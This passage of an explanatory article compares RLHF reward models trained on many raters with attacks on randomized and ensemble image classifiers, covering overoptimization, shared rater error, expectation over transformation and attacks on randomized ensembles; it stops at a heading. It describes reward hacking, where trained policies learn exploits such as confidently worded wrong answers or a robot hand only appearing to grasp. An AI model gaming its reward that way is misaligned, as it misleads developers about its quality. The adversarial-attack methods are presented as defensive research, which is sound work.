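# Training AI on the approval of many different raters, compared with attacking randomized and ensemble defences

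## How rater approval becomes a training signal, and what a randomized defence is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of what the models produce. Developers turned to it because much of what they want from a language model, such as tact, clarity or a sensible refusal, has no formula and no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that people can still say which of two answers is better, and that this is often far easier than writing an ideal answer. Lambert (2025), in a textbook of the same title, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

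The people who give the opinions are called raters. They disagree with one another, and the same rater may give a different verdict on a different day. An AI model that does the same work is called a judge, and judges have similar faults. Machine-learning security researchers have studied a situation that looks similar, in which defenders make programs behave randomly so that they are harder to fool, but attackers still fool them.

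### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI established the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models. About 40 hired contractors first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. This produced the first version of the policy, the usual name for the model being trained to generate responses. For each new prompt, contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the next model, which was trained on these comparisons, overfit after a single pass, so the company went back to treating each ranking as one unit.

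In a simple comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of rater feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number, the score r. Developers fit it with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

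P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

The chance that a rater picks the first response depends only on how much higher its score is than the second's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, two points to 88%, and four points to 98%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

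The formula allows for raters who choose inconsistently, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. Suppose seven raters in ten like bullet points and three can't stand them. The formula treats this group the same as ten people who each mildly like bullet points and choose against them three times in ten.

### Optimizing against the reward model

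Once fitted, the reward model is used in place of the raters, who could never read every response that training generates. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on learning from feedback, sets n to 1,024 by default.

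Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's version also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. This movement is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and rises as their probabilities differ more.

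*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt and each response is scored. The training signal for a response is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Training therefore makes responses that score above the group's mean more likely and those that score below it less likely.

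With all of these methods, optimization raises a number, the proxy score, that only approximates what the developers want. To track true quality during optimization, researchers need a second, more trusted measure that is never used in training, called the gold score. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at the task that the reward model scores, for instance by writing long, confident answers, but that task is not quite the one the developers want done.

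The measurements go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimized against those proxies. As optimization continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

How far a policy can safely be optimized against a proxy reward depends on how much rater data the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Raising K well past log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter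 gold model and much smaller proxies, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M, so by the formula alone, 500 times as much labelling raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

### Adversarial examples and randomized defences

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or emails into spam and wanted mail. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the altered input be close to the original by some measure of distance, and that the classifier give it a wrong label. For images, one common limit lets each colour value change by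 at most 8 steps out of 256, and the two pictures look identical to a person. A spammer who gets past a filter by misspelling "lottery" and adding a line about the weather has also made an adversarial example.

A white-box attacker, such as a spammer with a stolen copy of the filter, has the classifier itself and can compute its gradient. The gradient lists, for each number in the input, how much and in which direction the output would move if that number changed slightly. The attacker nudges all the numbers at once in the most damaging direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps. A black-box attacker has no gradient and must learn from the answers to queries, as a spammer does by mailing test messages to their own account to see which arrive.

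An ensemble is a set of classifiers that decide together. For example, three spam filters might vote on each message and block it if at least two flag it. A randomized defence transforms the input at random before classifying it, or uses a classifier that is itself random. A mail server that picks one of three filters at random for each message is a randomized ensemble. The spammer may know all three filters but not which one will check the next message. When Athalye and colleagues test randomized defences, they likewise assume that the attacker knows the whole system and the probabilities of each random choice, but not its outcome.

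Randomized defences looked promising because a gradient computed on one random draw shows how to beat that draw, but the next draw has a different gradient. An attack that uses one sample at a time gets a poor estimate of which direction to move in, and may fail for that reason alone. Athalye and colleagues class this among "obfuscated gradients", where the gradients mislead the attacker but the adversarial examples still exist. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

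### Four parts of a rater's score

Nobody designed the inconsistency of raters, and it has several sources. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency. What averaging does to a rater's error depends on which kind of error it is, so it helps to split the score that rater r gives to response y into four parts:

s_r(y) = q(y) + c(y) + h_r(y) + e

Here q is the quality of the response, and c is the shared error, the part of the raters' error that remains after averaging over all of them. h_r is how rater r consistently differs from the others in taste, skill or gullibility, and it averages to zero over all raters. Finally, e is noise that varies each time, even when the same rater judges the same response.

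In this example, Ana, Ben, who is an accountant, and Chloe each mark two responses to a tax question out of ten. One response is correct but curt, and the other is wrong but fluent and very confidently worded. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Rater | q | c | h_r | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | Ana | 7 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 7 |
| Correct, curt | Ben | 7 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 9 |
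| Correct, curt | Chloe | 7 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Correct, curt | **Average** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **7** |
| Wrong, confident | Ana | 4 | +4 | +2 | −1 | 9 |
| Wrong, confident | Ben | 4 | +4 | −3 | +1 | 6 |
| Wrong, confident | Chloe | 4 | +4 | +1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, confident | **Average** | 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | **8** |

The wrong answer wins on average, eight to seven, although Ben saw through it. If someone put the curt answer to Chloe again next week she might give it a six, because the noise would differ, but she would still tend to mark it a point below the average rater. (With only three raters the noise would rarely cancel as neatly as it does here. With thousands it nearly would.)

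Raters need not all make the shared error to the same degree. Leaving noise aside, Ana overrates the confident answer by six points, Ben by one and Chloe by five, and c is the mean of these, four points. The value of c depends on who the raters are. In a pool of accountants like Ben, it would be about one point, and the correct answer would win.

The quality term, q, is not always easy to define. Its meaning is clear enough for a tax question, but one can argue that the quality of a poem is little more than the raters' tastes. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open choice whether to estimate the average person's preference, a subgroup's, each individual's, or some aggregate that holds up when people's preferences conflict.

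Existing research tends to model only some of the four parts. Dubois and colleagues built both h_r and e into their simulated raters. They used 13 judges, made from different language models and prompts, to imitate a varied pool, then flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate one person's inconsistency. A common statistical refinement gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. If one response scores a point higher than another, a rater with reliability 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time. This captures how noisy each rater is but assumes they all want the same thing, so it leaves out h_r as a difference in taste. Aouad and colleagues tested noise alone by drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The same curve still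 fitted, though a little less tightly. They guess that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

Such experiments most easily miss the shared error. When one gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, the labels cannot share an error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more familiar example, a labeller who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. This error is nearly all h_r if one rater in a thousand makes it, but much of it is c, the shared error, if most raters do.

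An exploit is a feature of a response that raises approval without raising quality, like the confident tone of the wrong tax answer. Training can favour exploits even if nobody is looking for them, because optimization favours whatever scores well. Both training on many raters and attacking a randomized defence involve an evaluator whose next verdict is uncertain but whose average can be estimated from many verdicts. The attacker succeeds by finding an input that fools the defence on average. The question is whether training similarly finds responses that win over the average rater without being any better.

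## Attacks that target the average of a randomized defence

Expectation over transformation (EOT) comes from work on physical objects. An altered picture that fools a classifier on a computer often stops working when it is printed and viewed from a different position. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, cite altered road signs that fooled an object detector from half a metre away but not from a metre and a half. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to solve this problem. The method optimizes one object against a range of viewpoints at once, and it produced three-dimensional objects that fooled classifiers in the real world. A randomized defence gives the attacker much the same difficulty, since the classifier receives a different version of the input each time.

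### How the attack works

Suppose a classifier f first applies a transformation t to its input x, such as a small rotation or a crop, and draws t at random from a set T. Pixel changes that work well on a picture rotated to the left may do nothing for the same picture rotated to the right, or even help the classifier. With EOT, the attacker optimizes the average output over all the transformations, each weighted by how often the defence uses it:

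E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x)) ]

This average has a usable gradient because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E_{t∼T} [ f(t(x)) ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Computing the right-hand side exactly could take thousands of transformations, but a few random draws give an unbiased estimate. At each step the attacker draws k transformations, computes the gradient through each, averages the k gradients and moves x a little in that direction. If x is now further from the original than the rules allow, the attacker moves it back within the limit, then repeats the process with k new transformations. Without the averaging (k = 1), this is the usual step-by-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

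Take a defence that shifts every image either left or right, with equal probability. After either shift, the right label leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the classifier makes a mistake if the lead falls below zero. The attacker may brighten one of three pixels by one step, with these (invented) effects on the lead:

| Pixel | Image shifted left | Image shifted right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
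| A | −6 | +5 | −0.5 |
| B | +5 | −6 | −0.5 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −3 |

An attacker who computes the gradient for the left shift alone will brighten pixel A. The lead then drops to −4 if the image shifts left but rises to 7 if it shifts right, so the attack works half the time. An attacker who uses the gradient averaged over both shifts will brighten pixel C, which lowers the lead to −1 either way. Against either shift alone, A or B would lower the lead further, but only C works on both.

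The attacker also needs enough draws to see this. If three draws out of four happen to be left shifts, the average for pixel A is −3.25, and A looks better than C. With four draws per estimate, the attacker picks the wrong pixel 62.5% of the time. The error rate falls to 11% with ten draws and to under 2% with thirty.

Arnab and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network that labels every pixel of a photograph and can process it at three sizes. An attack computed at full size left the network with 15.5% of its normal score at full size but 96.9% at half size. When they computed the attack on all three sizes together, the network kept between 16.8% and 20.4% of its normal score at each size.

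### The defences of 2017 and 2018

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the simplest randomized defences. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position inside a frame of 331 by 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence needed no retraining and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2.7 percentage points. Combined with a classifier that had been trained on adversarial examples, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

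Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the randomness. They chose 21 fixed patterns, covering five sizes and up to five positions each, and optimized adversarial examples against all 21 together. On Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, one many-step attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% with those patterns, but only to 62.9% with fresh random ones. A cruder attack that took a single large step reduced accuracy with fresh patterns to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all possible patterns "computationally impossible" and thought it might not even converge.

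Athalye and colleagues showed that it was neither. The earlier attack had overfit to its 21 patterns, so they used EOT and drew new patterns at every step. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. They also required the classifier to give a particular wrong label, chosen in advance, which is harder than causing any mistake. Because a lucky draw could make a weak attack look successful, they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

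The overfitting already shows in one of Xie and colleagues' own tests. They limited the defence to four padding positions, one pixel apart, and optimized against three of them. At the fourth position, where the optimization had not rewarded success, accuracy was still 70.2% under the stronger of their two many-step attacks.

Athalye and colleagues examined this defence and eight others from the same 2018 conference. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Another randomized defence switched off some of the network's neurons at random, but was more likely to keep the most active ones. Its designers had tested it against a single gradient step computed on a single draw. By averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs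 in ten classes.

A third group of defences rebuilt the image before classifying it, for instance by replacing small patches with similar patches from clean photographs. The best of these had kept accuracy above 60%, which their designers attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draw. Part of the rebuilding had no gradient, so averaging alone was not enough. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defence but computed the gradient as if the rebuilding step had left the image unchanged, an approximation known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Combined with EOT, this also reduced accuracy to 0%.

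### The average is itself a classifier

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, describe what such attacks are aimed at. If T(x) is the randomly transformed input, the average output

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

is always the same for a given x. The transformation is random, but F is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and it is F that EOT attacks. By the law of large numbers, anybody who can run the defence can approximate F as closely as they like by averaging more runs. Hill and colleagues argue that defenders should use F too and give the label that wins on average, since a single draw can be wrong by bad luck.

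Hill and colleagues' own defence makes 1,500 small random adjustments to an image, guided by a model of what natural images look like, and averages the classifier's output over 150 such runs. The strength of the attack levelled off at 20 to 30 runs per step, but judging whether an attack had succeeded took more. With about 10 runs, many images changed label from one test to the next, although the classifier consistently got them right with about 150. Testing with only 10 would have counted some chance errors as successful attacks, so Hill and colleagues computed their attacks with 15 runs and checked each apparent success with 150.

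Their result also shows that finding the average does not always break the defence. Under the averaging attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.1% to 54.9%, while a well-known non-randomized classifier trained on adversarial examples had 45.8% accuracy under attack. The random adjustments had made F a different classifier from f and a harder one to fool, and only the properties of F matter against an attacker who can average.

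### Too little randomness, or too much to keep

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether the attackers had needed EOT at all. They repeated earlier attacks with one draw per step, adjusting the size and number of steps. This table gives the number of gradients each attack computed per image, and how often it succeeded in causing any mistake:

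| Randomized defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Attacks without EOT succeeded against two more recent defences 98.4% and 96.1% of the time. They work because taking many small steps already averages over the defence's random choices. In the shifted-image example, suppose the attacker can change all three pixels by amounts proportional to the numbers in the table. A step against the left shift brightens A by 6 and C by 3 and darkens B by 5. The next step, against the right shift, darkens A by 5 and brightens B by 6 and C by 3. After both steps, A and B are up by 1 and C is up by 6, which is close to the direction EOT would have found.

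Averaging several random draws at each step began to help only when Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested a defence that adds heavy random noise to the image. Using 1,000 gradients in total, an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time, and one that took 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time.

More randomness creates a different problem for the defender. A classifier does badly on heavily distorted images if it has never seen any, so developers usually train it further on images that have gone through the defence, which teaches it to ignore the distortion. If it learned to do so perfectly, its output and the attacker's gradient would be the same as with no transformation.

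Gao, Shumailov and colleagues prove this for a simple case. The inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, scattered around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier guesses the class from the sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, which both shifts and blurs the input. For random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

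| Stage | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column is the measure of robustness they use, and the defence improves it. But the improvement is largest at the stage where the classifier is least accurate on unattacked inputs, and it disappears as that accuracy recovers. In this example, the defended classifier keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack, but it starts with so few that it still gets fewer inputs right than the undefended classifier at every stage before the vote.

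Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found similar results on photographs when they tested up to six transformations from BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a 2019 defence that applies many random changes to an image, such as blurring, added noise and colour shifts. Further training on transformed images raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

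### Stronger attacks and combined defences

BaRT had gone unbroken for three years, partly because its designers tested it with poor gradients. They had trained small neural networks to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through those networks. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defence and found that this attack reduced its accuracy to 52%. When they used the true gradient wherever one existed, accuracy fell to 25%.

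Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, tuning its transformations with an automated search. On a ten-class set of photographs, its accuracy was 89% without an attack and 71% under ordinary EOT. They lowered it to 6% with a better attack, which still optimized an average over random transformations but used less noisy estimates of the gradient. Ordinary EOT computes how wrong the classifier is on each draw and averages the results. The better attack averaged the classifier's raw outputs first, then measured how far the best wrong label was ahead of the right one. It also reduced the influence of some parts of the network on the gradient and carried over momentum from earlier steps.

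For well-behaved functions, the remaining error after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Once the second term dominates, halving the noise reduces the error as much as taking four times as many steps. Neural networks are not well-behaved in this sense, but the attacks with the least noisy gradients were still the strongest. The 71% therefore mostly reflected how badly ordinary EOT had estimated the gradient. A tester who uses only ordinary EOT will overestimate how well the defence protects against a more careful attacker.

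He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences makes a stronger one. They tried three combinations, two with parts chosen to complement each other and one that joined three independent defences. An attacker who knew the design beat every combination, and each part on its own, with small changes to the images. Combining defences gives real protection only if an input that fools one part tends to fail against another, and here an attacker could find inputs that fooled all the parts together.

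Whether an attacker needs EOT against a randomized ensemble also depends on how much its members differ. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that plain PGD was very effective against randomized ensembles whose members had the same architecture and ordinary training, because an example that fooled one member fooled the others. An ensemble of more diverse models could withstand PGD without EOT, but it withstood AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, much less well.

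A more recent defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 images from CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 62%. The defence combines its layers with a rule that resists outliers, which also hid useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the attack against a version that used a plain average instead, and the resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy to 33%. Adding EOT lowered it to 28%, and using more steps, more draws and a different measure of error lowered it to 11%. In a separate test, using more than 100 draws per step did not consistently improve the attack.

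The first version of their report overstated the damage because a bug let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the rules allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke most of the defence.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Designers of randomized defences now usually run EOT themselves. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests its defence with AutoAttack and EOT, PGD of up to 100 steps, a gradient-free attack, and adversarial examples made for another network. Accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, which suggests that the gradients were informative and the attack had not got stuck. Older defences still do badly in such tests. In *DRIFT* (2025), BaRT fell below 10% accuracy on two networks under attacks that took account of the defence, while the paper's new defence stayed above 50%. The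 new defence's designers reported its figure themselves, as BaRT's designers did with its early figures.

Much of the recent work concerns diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Averaging takes a lot of computation here because every draw requires a run of the image model. *NADD* (2026) uses 20 draws at each of 200 steps on CIFAR-10, or 4,000 runs per image. A tester may overrate the defence by using too little computation for the attack, or underrate it by using too few draws to check the result. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that these defences sometimes misclassify an image by chance that they would otherwise get right.

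*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences, and one in which PGD with EOT was more effective. The kind of change the attacker makes also matters. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard versions of diffusion purification against smooth, natural-looking changes that are hard for the image model to remove, again with 20 draws per step. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. Two newer versions were much more robust, although the attack required so much computation that the test was limited to 64 images.

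*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that even EOT is not a sufficient test, because the attacker optimizes against one set of random draws and then faces another. The paper treats this as attacking one system with examples made for a different one. Averaging reduces the noise in the attacker's gradient, but the defence's next draw is still random. The objection matters most if draws differ so much that no single input fools most of them, as can happen with some randomized ensembles. It matters less for the resizing and padding defence, which the same altered image fooled ten times out of ten.

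Randomness slows down black-box attackers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues make this exception for attackers with few queries in a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes one such defence, which multiplies the classifier's raw outputs by a random factor. An attacker can send each query k times and average the answers, so 1,000 rounds with k = 10 take 10,000 queries. This attack succeeded about 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defence and 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against random logit scaling, and widening the range of the random factor reduced its success further because the attacker then needed more queries to recover the true scores. This may be useful to a service that limits or charges for queries. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument when the attacker has a copy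 of the classifier. They argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead distorts the reported scores in a consistent direction. It kept its performance against EOT, which the paper tentatively attributes to the difference between variance and bias. Averaging more answers cancels random variation but not an error that every answer shares. When developers average the ratings of a group, any error the raters share survives for the same reason, but it misleads the developers rather than an attacker.

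## When random choice between classifiers gives real protection

Averaging over a randomized defence helps an attacker only if some single input often fools whichever classifier the defence picks. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers at random, and no input fools both. The attacker then has to choose which classifier to fool, and fails whenever the defence picks the other one.

### The case for randomness

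Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with points on a line, retold here with machine parts. Half of the parts are good and measure 0. A quarter are too small and measure −1, and a quarter are too large and measure +1. One checker rejects anything below −0.5, and another rejects anything above +0.5. Without an attack, each is wrong about a quarter of the parts, because it ignores faults in the other direction. An attacker can shift any measurement by up to 1 and wants as many wrong verdicts as possible:

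| Parts | Either checker alone | One checker picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good (half of all parts) | Always wrong | Wrong half the time |
| Faulty (half of all parts) | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| **All parts** | **100% wrong** | **75% wrong** |

Random choice protects the good parts because a shift to −1 fools only the first checker and a shift to +1 fools only the second. It doesn't protect the faulty parts, because a measurement of 0 fools both.

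If the attacker always shifts good parts upwards, the defender can switch to the checker that looks for small parts and be wrong only about the faulty half. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a coin for each good part. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that the contest between attacker and classifier always has at least an approximate equilibrium if both sides may randomize.

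Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, argued that a fixed classifier cannot reach an equilibrium with an attacker. The attacker pushes inputs just across the boundary between two classes. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where they land, but this moves the boundary, and the attacker can push other inputs across the new one. They suggest switching at random between the old classifier and the relabelled one. In their small example, eight attacks work against the original classifier. Moving the boundary stops five and creates four, which leaves seven. Tossing a coin between the two boundaries leaves two attacks that always work and nine that work half the time, or 6.5 on average.

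They prove that for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better, but the theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomize and incurs a penalty for each input it alters (or for how far it moves the input). In the proof for a per-input penalty, the defence uses the second classifier so rarely that the penalty for fooling only that classifier exceeds the attacker's gain. Without a penalty, that argument fails. In the machine-parts example, attacks carry no penalty, and a checker that rejects every part beats the random pair because it is wrong only 50% of the time.

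Whether randomness helps therefore depends partly on which fixed classifiers the defender could have used instead. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a randomized ensemble beats every classifier in the set it draws from. It also describes a larger set of fixed classifiers that includes one that performs as well as the ensemble. Most of this theory covers only two classes. With more classes, randomization can play a "crucial role", according to *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025).

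Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture. They trained one classifier on adversarial examples in the usual way, then trained a second on adversarial examples that fool the first. The defence used the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a classifier with the usual adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the mixture was slightly worse, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. The attacker knew both classifiers and their probabilities, so the attack used the exact average over the two, without the sampling noise that had weakened earlier tests.

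### An attack that averaging misses

The result did not hold up. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that even an attack using the exact averaged gradient can miss changes that would fool the ensemble. The attacker wants to raise the chance of a mistake, but this chance jumps when an input crosses a classifier's boundary and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Attacks therefore average a smoother measure of how wrong each classifier is, but the input that raises this average most is not always the one most likely to cause a mistake.

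Suppose the attacker can move an input a distance of 1 in any direction. The first classifier's boundary lies 0.8 to the east, and the second's lies 0.8 to the north. The averaged gradient points north-east. A full step that way moves the input about 0.71 east and 0.71 north, which falls short of both boundaries. A full step due east would fool the first classifier, and so would fool the ensemble half the time. A tester who used only the averaged gradient would conclude this input was safe.

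Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most. For each, it estimates the smallest change to the input that would cross that classifier's decision boundary, and adds it to the changes already made. It keeps the addition only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for classifiers with straight boundaries, the attack finds a harmful change whenever one exists, provided every member classified the original input correctly.

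They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with several networks and tested it both ways. These are some of the accuracies under attack:

| Images and network | Single classifier | Ensemble, averaged gradient | Ensemble, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (small) | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (larger) | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

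The apparent gain of 15 points on the small network became a loss of five. Running the averaged attack from ten random starting points left accuracy slightly higher, at 63.0%, so it did not help the attacker. In the compass example, the attacker would still head north-east from a new starting point.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for one of them left each of the others about 87% accurate, yet a single input could often fool all three. A random choice among the three was 43.4% accurate under the averaged attack and 14.9% accurate under the new attack. For accuracy to be that low, all three classifiers must have been wrong at once on at least 55% of the images.

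Other randomized ensembles have failed in similar ways. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes one with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it, though the main cause there was gradient masking in the individual members. Meunier and colleagues reported that their mixtures gained a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and took 4 to 12 times as long to train. They also used averaging attacks, so even that small gain is doubtful.

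### When mixing helps

A year later the same researchers worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. In Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, η₁ and η₂ are the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong. Let d be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change. If the defence picks each classifier half the time, its error under attack is

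½ (η₁ + η₂ − d)

Mixing beats the better classifier if, and only if, d is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂.

Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A on 50 of 100 photographs and classifier B on 60. If there are 30 photographs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change, an even mixture makes 40 mistakes on average, ten fewer than A alone. If there are only six such photographs, the mixture makes 52 mistakes on average, so using A alone is better. Mixing helps when the classifiers are about equally robust and the same altered input seldom fools both. If B can be fooled on more than twice as many inputs as A, no mixture of the two can beat A.

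With two classifiers, either the even mixture or the better classifier alone always does at least as well as an uneven mixture. The best mixture for Pinot and colleagues' method had seemed to be about 90 to 10, which was a sign of faulty measurement. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool that method's second classifier on every image. If so, the mixture's reported accuracy of 55% is impossible. An attacker who fools the first classifier on 58% of images, and the second on the rest, causes an error rate of 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 42%, or about 55%, so the accuracy could not have been above about 45%.

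Random choice can give real gains if the members are more evenly matched. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five networks in turn, each on adversarial examples aimed at the ensemble so far, including the network being trained. Under their stronger attack, random choice among the five had 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 42.0% for a single network. Five networks trained separately from different random starting points reached 45.8%, so most of the gain did not require training against the ensemble. In theory, random choice among five equally robust networks could cut the error under attack to a fifth, from 58% to about 12%. The error fell only to 52.6%, because many adversarial examples fool several members.

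With four members each, an ordinary ensemble had 46.3% accuracy and the randomized one 46.4%. The practical benefit of randomizing here was mostly that it needed a quarter of the computation, since it runs only one network per image.

Ordinary ensembles also do poorly when their members share weaknesses. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on adversarial examples made for other models. The ensembles averaged 0.87 balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class), lower than some of the single models.

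### Retries favour the attacker

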